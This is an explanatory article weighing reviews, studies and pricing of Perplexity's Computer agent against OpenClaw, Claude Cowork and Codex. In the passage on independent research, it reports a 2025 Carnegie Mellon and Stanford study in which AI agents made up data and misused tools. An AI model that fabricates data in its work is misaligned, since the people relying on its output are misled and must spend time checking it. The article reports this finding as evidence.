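AInauten's *I gave Perplexity's agentic AI 5 complex tasks* briefly summarizes a review of the Mac app. The reviewer was impressed and would use the agent again. But the summary leaves out what the five tasks were, how long they took, what they cost and which version the reviewer tested. AInauten sensibly adds that little can be learned from one review about long runs, logins or failures.

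*I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week* (Ahmed, 2026) reviews the cloud version in much more detail. It describes a week of business tasks in March, and Ahmed later published a revised review.

| Task | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find partners for an automation business | A clean presentation, but with poorly targeted companies | Minutes, compared with two to three hours by hand |
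| Compare ten speech-to-text companies | A working dashboard with prices, ratings and complaints | 400 to 500 credits |
| Match 50 venture capital firms to a business | A ranked spreadsheet, with one investor's relevant public posts | About 20 minutes, compared with six hours by hand |
| Find business ideas in online discussions | One idea Ahmed valued: tools that check AI output | Minutes, compared with hours by hand |

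The outputs were rarely finished. Ahmed edited all of them, corrected subtle errors in company data, and recommends 15 to 20 minutes of checking for each complex task. Even with that checking, the investor list would have taken about 40 minutes instead of six hours. Email drafts didn't save time, because Ahmed could write them faster by hand.

Some of these results may not be Ahmed's own. According to the March version, three of the tasks came from tests by the entrepreneur Jack Roberts, and Ahmed ran similar ones. That version often doesn't separate their results, and the revised version doesn't mention Roberts. Ahmed also wrote in March that an agent connected to Gmail for drafting could not read the whole mailbox, but Perplexity's help article lists permission to read, compose and send. The review still usefully describes what the agent did well, but none of these tasks involved files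 or apps on a Mac.

### Questions, memory and credits

According to VentureBeat, Perplexity promised in February that Computer would check in with users when it needed their input. But Ahmed's main complaint was that Computer never asked a clarifying question. When Ahmed wanted a list of "high-growth" software companies, the agent looked for those with the most employees, not the fastest-growing revenue. The mistake used about 200 credits, worth $2 at Perplexity's prices.

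Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports that Computer asked an open clarifying question in 16.9% of the sessions studied from late February to late May. At that rate, a person who ran ten tasks would have about a one-in-six chance of never seeing a question. Ahmed's experience is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that the agent was unable to ask.

In March, Ahmed predicted that Perplexity would add a planning step within six months. Plan previews arrived less than two months later and might well have exposed the mistake about high-growth companies.

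Ahmed also complained that Computer remembered nothing between tasks, apart from up to 1,500 characters of custom instructions. Users had to explain their preferences again or keep their own templates. Perplexity's Brain, introduced in July, addresses this by recording what the agent did and what worked, according to Product Hunt. Ahmed's revised review mentions the Windows release of 28 July but still describes each task as starting from scratch, which seems out of date.

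The complaint about credits has lasted longer. Zieminski (2026) reviewed the product in November after nine months of near-daily use, and in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* gave it 9 out of 10 for turning research into finished work but only 5 out of 10 for predictable costs.

In an earlier article, Zieminski described a Reddit user who asked Computer to find and fix bugs in a program with 280,000 lines of code. The job used 21,000 credits, and the agent then used another 2,000 trying to upload the result to GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The credits were worth $230 in total, more than a month of Max costs. This is a second-hand account of an extreme case, but in their own review Zieminski also criticises the expensive loops that occur when Computer tries to put an app online.

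Zieminski (2026) wrote in *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* that plan previews directly addressed the problem of credits being spent before the user could intervene. In November, however, Zieminski found that the cost of individual tasks still varied widely. On 9 November Perplexity began including some weekly Computer use in paid Pro subscriptions, so Pro subscribers no longer have to buy credits for every task.

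### Perplexity's estimates of time saved

In March, Perplexity announced that Computer had done 3.25 years of work in four weeks and saved $1.6 million in labour costs. The figures came from internal testing of more than 16,000 queries, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*. Perplexity measured the results against benchmarks used by institutions such as McKinsey and Harvard, which suggests that it estimated how long people would have taken rather than timing them on the same work.

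The totals are hard to interpret without an hourly wage. If a working year is 2,080 hours, 3.25 years is 6,760 hours, or about 25 minutes per query. The saving is then about $237 an hour, which is closer to a consultant's fee than a typical employee's wage. If Perplexity counted every hour in a calendar year, the saving is a more ordinary $56 an hour, but "3.25 years" would equal almost 14 years of full-time work. PYMNTS doesn't mention any deduction for wrong answers or for the time employees spent checking answers.

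Perplexity's claim, however it was calculated, concerned the cloud product. PYMNTS connects it to Computer for Enterprise, which runs each session in its own virtual machine, according to VentureBeat. Perplexity also made the claim about a month before it released Personal Computer for the Mac, so it can't be evidence of how well the Mac release worked.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence. It used 10,000 pairs of almost identical requests, each pair typed by the same person into Perplexity's search engine and Computer, to avoid comparing easy searches with difficult jobs. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search engine. The researchers estimated that a task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person with only the search engine, a saving of 87%.

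The researchers estimated how long an experienced person would need for each action Computer had taken, rather than timing people doing the tasks by hand. An agent that takes unnecessary steps can therefore appear to save more human work. The 36 minutes seems to be Computer's 26 minutes plus an assumed 10 minutes of human supervision.

Even so, the agent was very likely faster on these tasks. Yang reports that it would keep its advantage even if the estimates for each human action were seven times too high. He describes the savings figures as approximate orders of magnitude, so the 87% figure is less reliable than the conclusion that the agent was faster.

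The evidence about quality is weaker. The study found signs of dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer queries and 2.9% of searches, based on whether users corrected the answer, reported an error or tried again in their next message. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed result counts as satisfied. It also notes that three of the four authors work for Perplexity.

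The study covers the first six weeks of Personal Computer, but readers can probably learn little about the product from it, because the researchers needed pairs of nearly identical requests, and few people would type "sort my Downloads folder" into a search engine. Only 7.9% of the Computer sessions used a connector, which also suggests that most of the work was research or writing.

Independent research also found that AI agents work quickly, but it gives more reason to worry about quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, PPC Land reports. The agents were 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but their work was worse, partly because they made up data and misused tools. PPC Land adds that automating tasks with AI slowed people's work by 17.7% once the researchers counted the time spent checking the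 AI's output. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap in quality is probably smaller now, but Ahmed and Zieminski still recommend reviewing the agent's work.

### Why a model's benchmark score is not enough

OSWorld is an established benchmark for agents that operate computers. It gives an agent tasks in ordinary desktop programs on a virtual machine, then uses scripts to check the result. For example, a script can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right number, regardless of what the agent says it did.

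AI companies use tests of this kind to compare models, but the results also depend on the agent framework, or harness, so a model's score doesn't apply to every product that uses it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) therefore examines how autonomous agents are by framework as well as by model, and takes account of the task's complexity. For example, an agent might write a standard sorting program without help but only assist with preparing a lecture on algorithms.

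Unlike a benchmark setup, Personal Computer uses several models at once, has a default orchestrator that changes, and depends on the user's permissions and apps. A high benchmark score for GPT-5.5 would make it more plausible that the agent could update a spreadsheet, but it wouldn't show how often Personal Computer updated the correct file.

Testing the whole product avoids this problem. Consumer Reports asked several browser agents to compare two laptops in a table. OpenAI's Atlas browser did this accurately in 2 minutes and 5 seconds, while Perplexity's Comet was inconsistent. This is useful evidence about Comet, but the task didn't require access to files or Mac apps. A good test of Personal Computer would give it 20 copies of the same messy Downloads folder and count how often it archived the wrong contract.

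### OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and Codex

Personal Computer entered a crowded market. heise compared its control of the Mac to that of OpenClaw, which is free software. Another competitor, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, is an agent for office work. Engadget noted that OpenAI's Codex, which began as a programming agent, became able to work with other Mac apps on 16 April, the same day Perplexity released Personal Computer.

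| April 2026 | Personal Computer | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Mac app, with models and heavier work in the cloud | The user's own machine, usually with cloud models | Desktop app, with models in the cloud | Desktop app or cloud, with models in the cloud |
| Models | More than 20, from several companies | Whichever the user connects | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
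| Files and apps | Connected folders, Mac apps, online services and Comet | Broad access to files, apps and settings | Chosen folders, apps and online services | Files, apps and online services |
| Remote control | iPhone | Messaging apps | Claude's phone app | Cloud coding tasks through ChatGPT |
| Price | $200 a month, plus any extra credits | Free software, plus model fees | Part of paid Claude plans, from $20 a month | Part of ChatGPT plans, including the $20 plan |

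The products could access similar things, so they differed mainly in price, choice of models and setup. Perplexity let people use models from several companies without opening an account with each one. OpenClaw also offered a choice of models but took more work to set up.

Perplexity charged ten times as much as the cheapest paid plans that included Cowork or Codex. For someone who only wanted to sort files or edit a few documents, one of those plans was probably a better choice in April. Perplexity's price was easier to justify for people who did a lot of research and wanted several companies' models to work on the same task.

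The products also differed in how predictable their costs were. Zieminski ranked Claude Cowork's costs as the most predictable because its subscription price is flat, and OpenClaw's as the least because fees to model companies can rise without limit. Perplexity's ranked in between because it combines a subscription with credits. Asplund describes this as a move towards usage-based pricing with no ceiling on what a customer might spend, although customers can set their own caps.

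The April comparison is out of date on price and on where the agent runs. Pro subscribers have been able to use Personal Computer for $20 a month since May, and its agent has been able to run entirely on the Mac since October.
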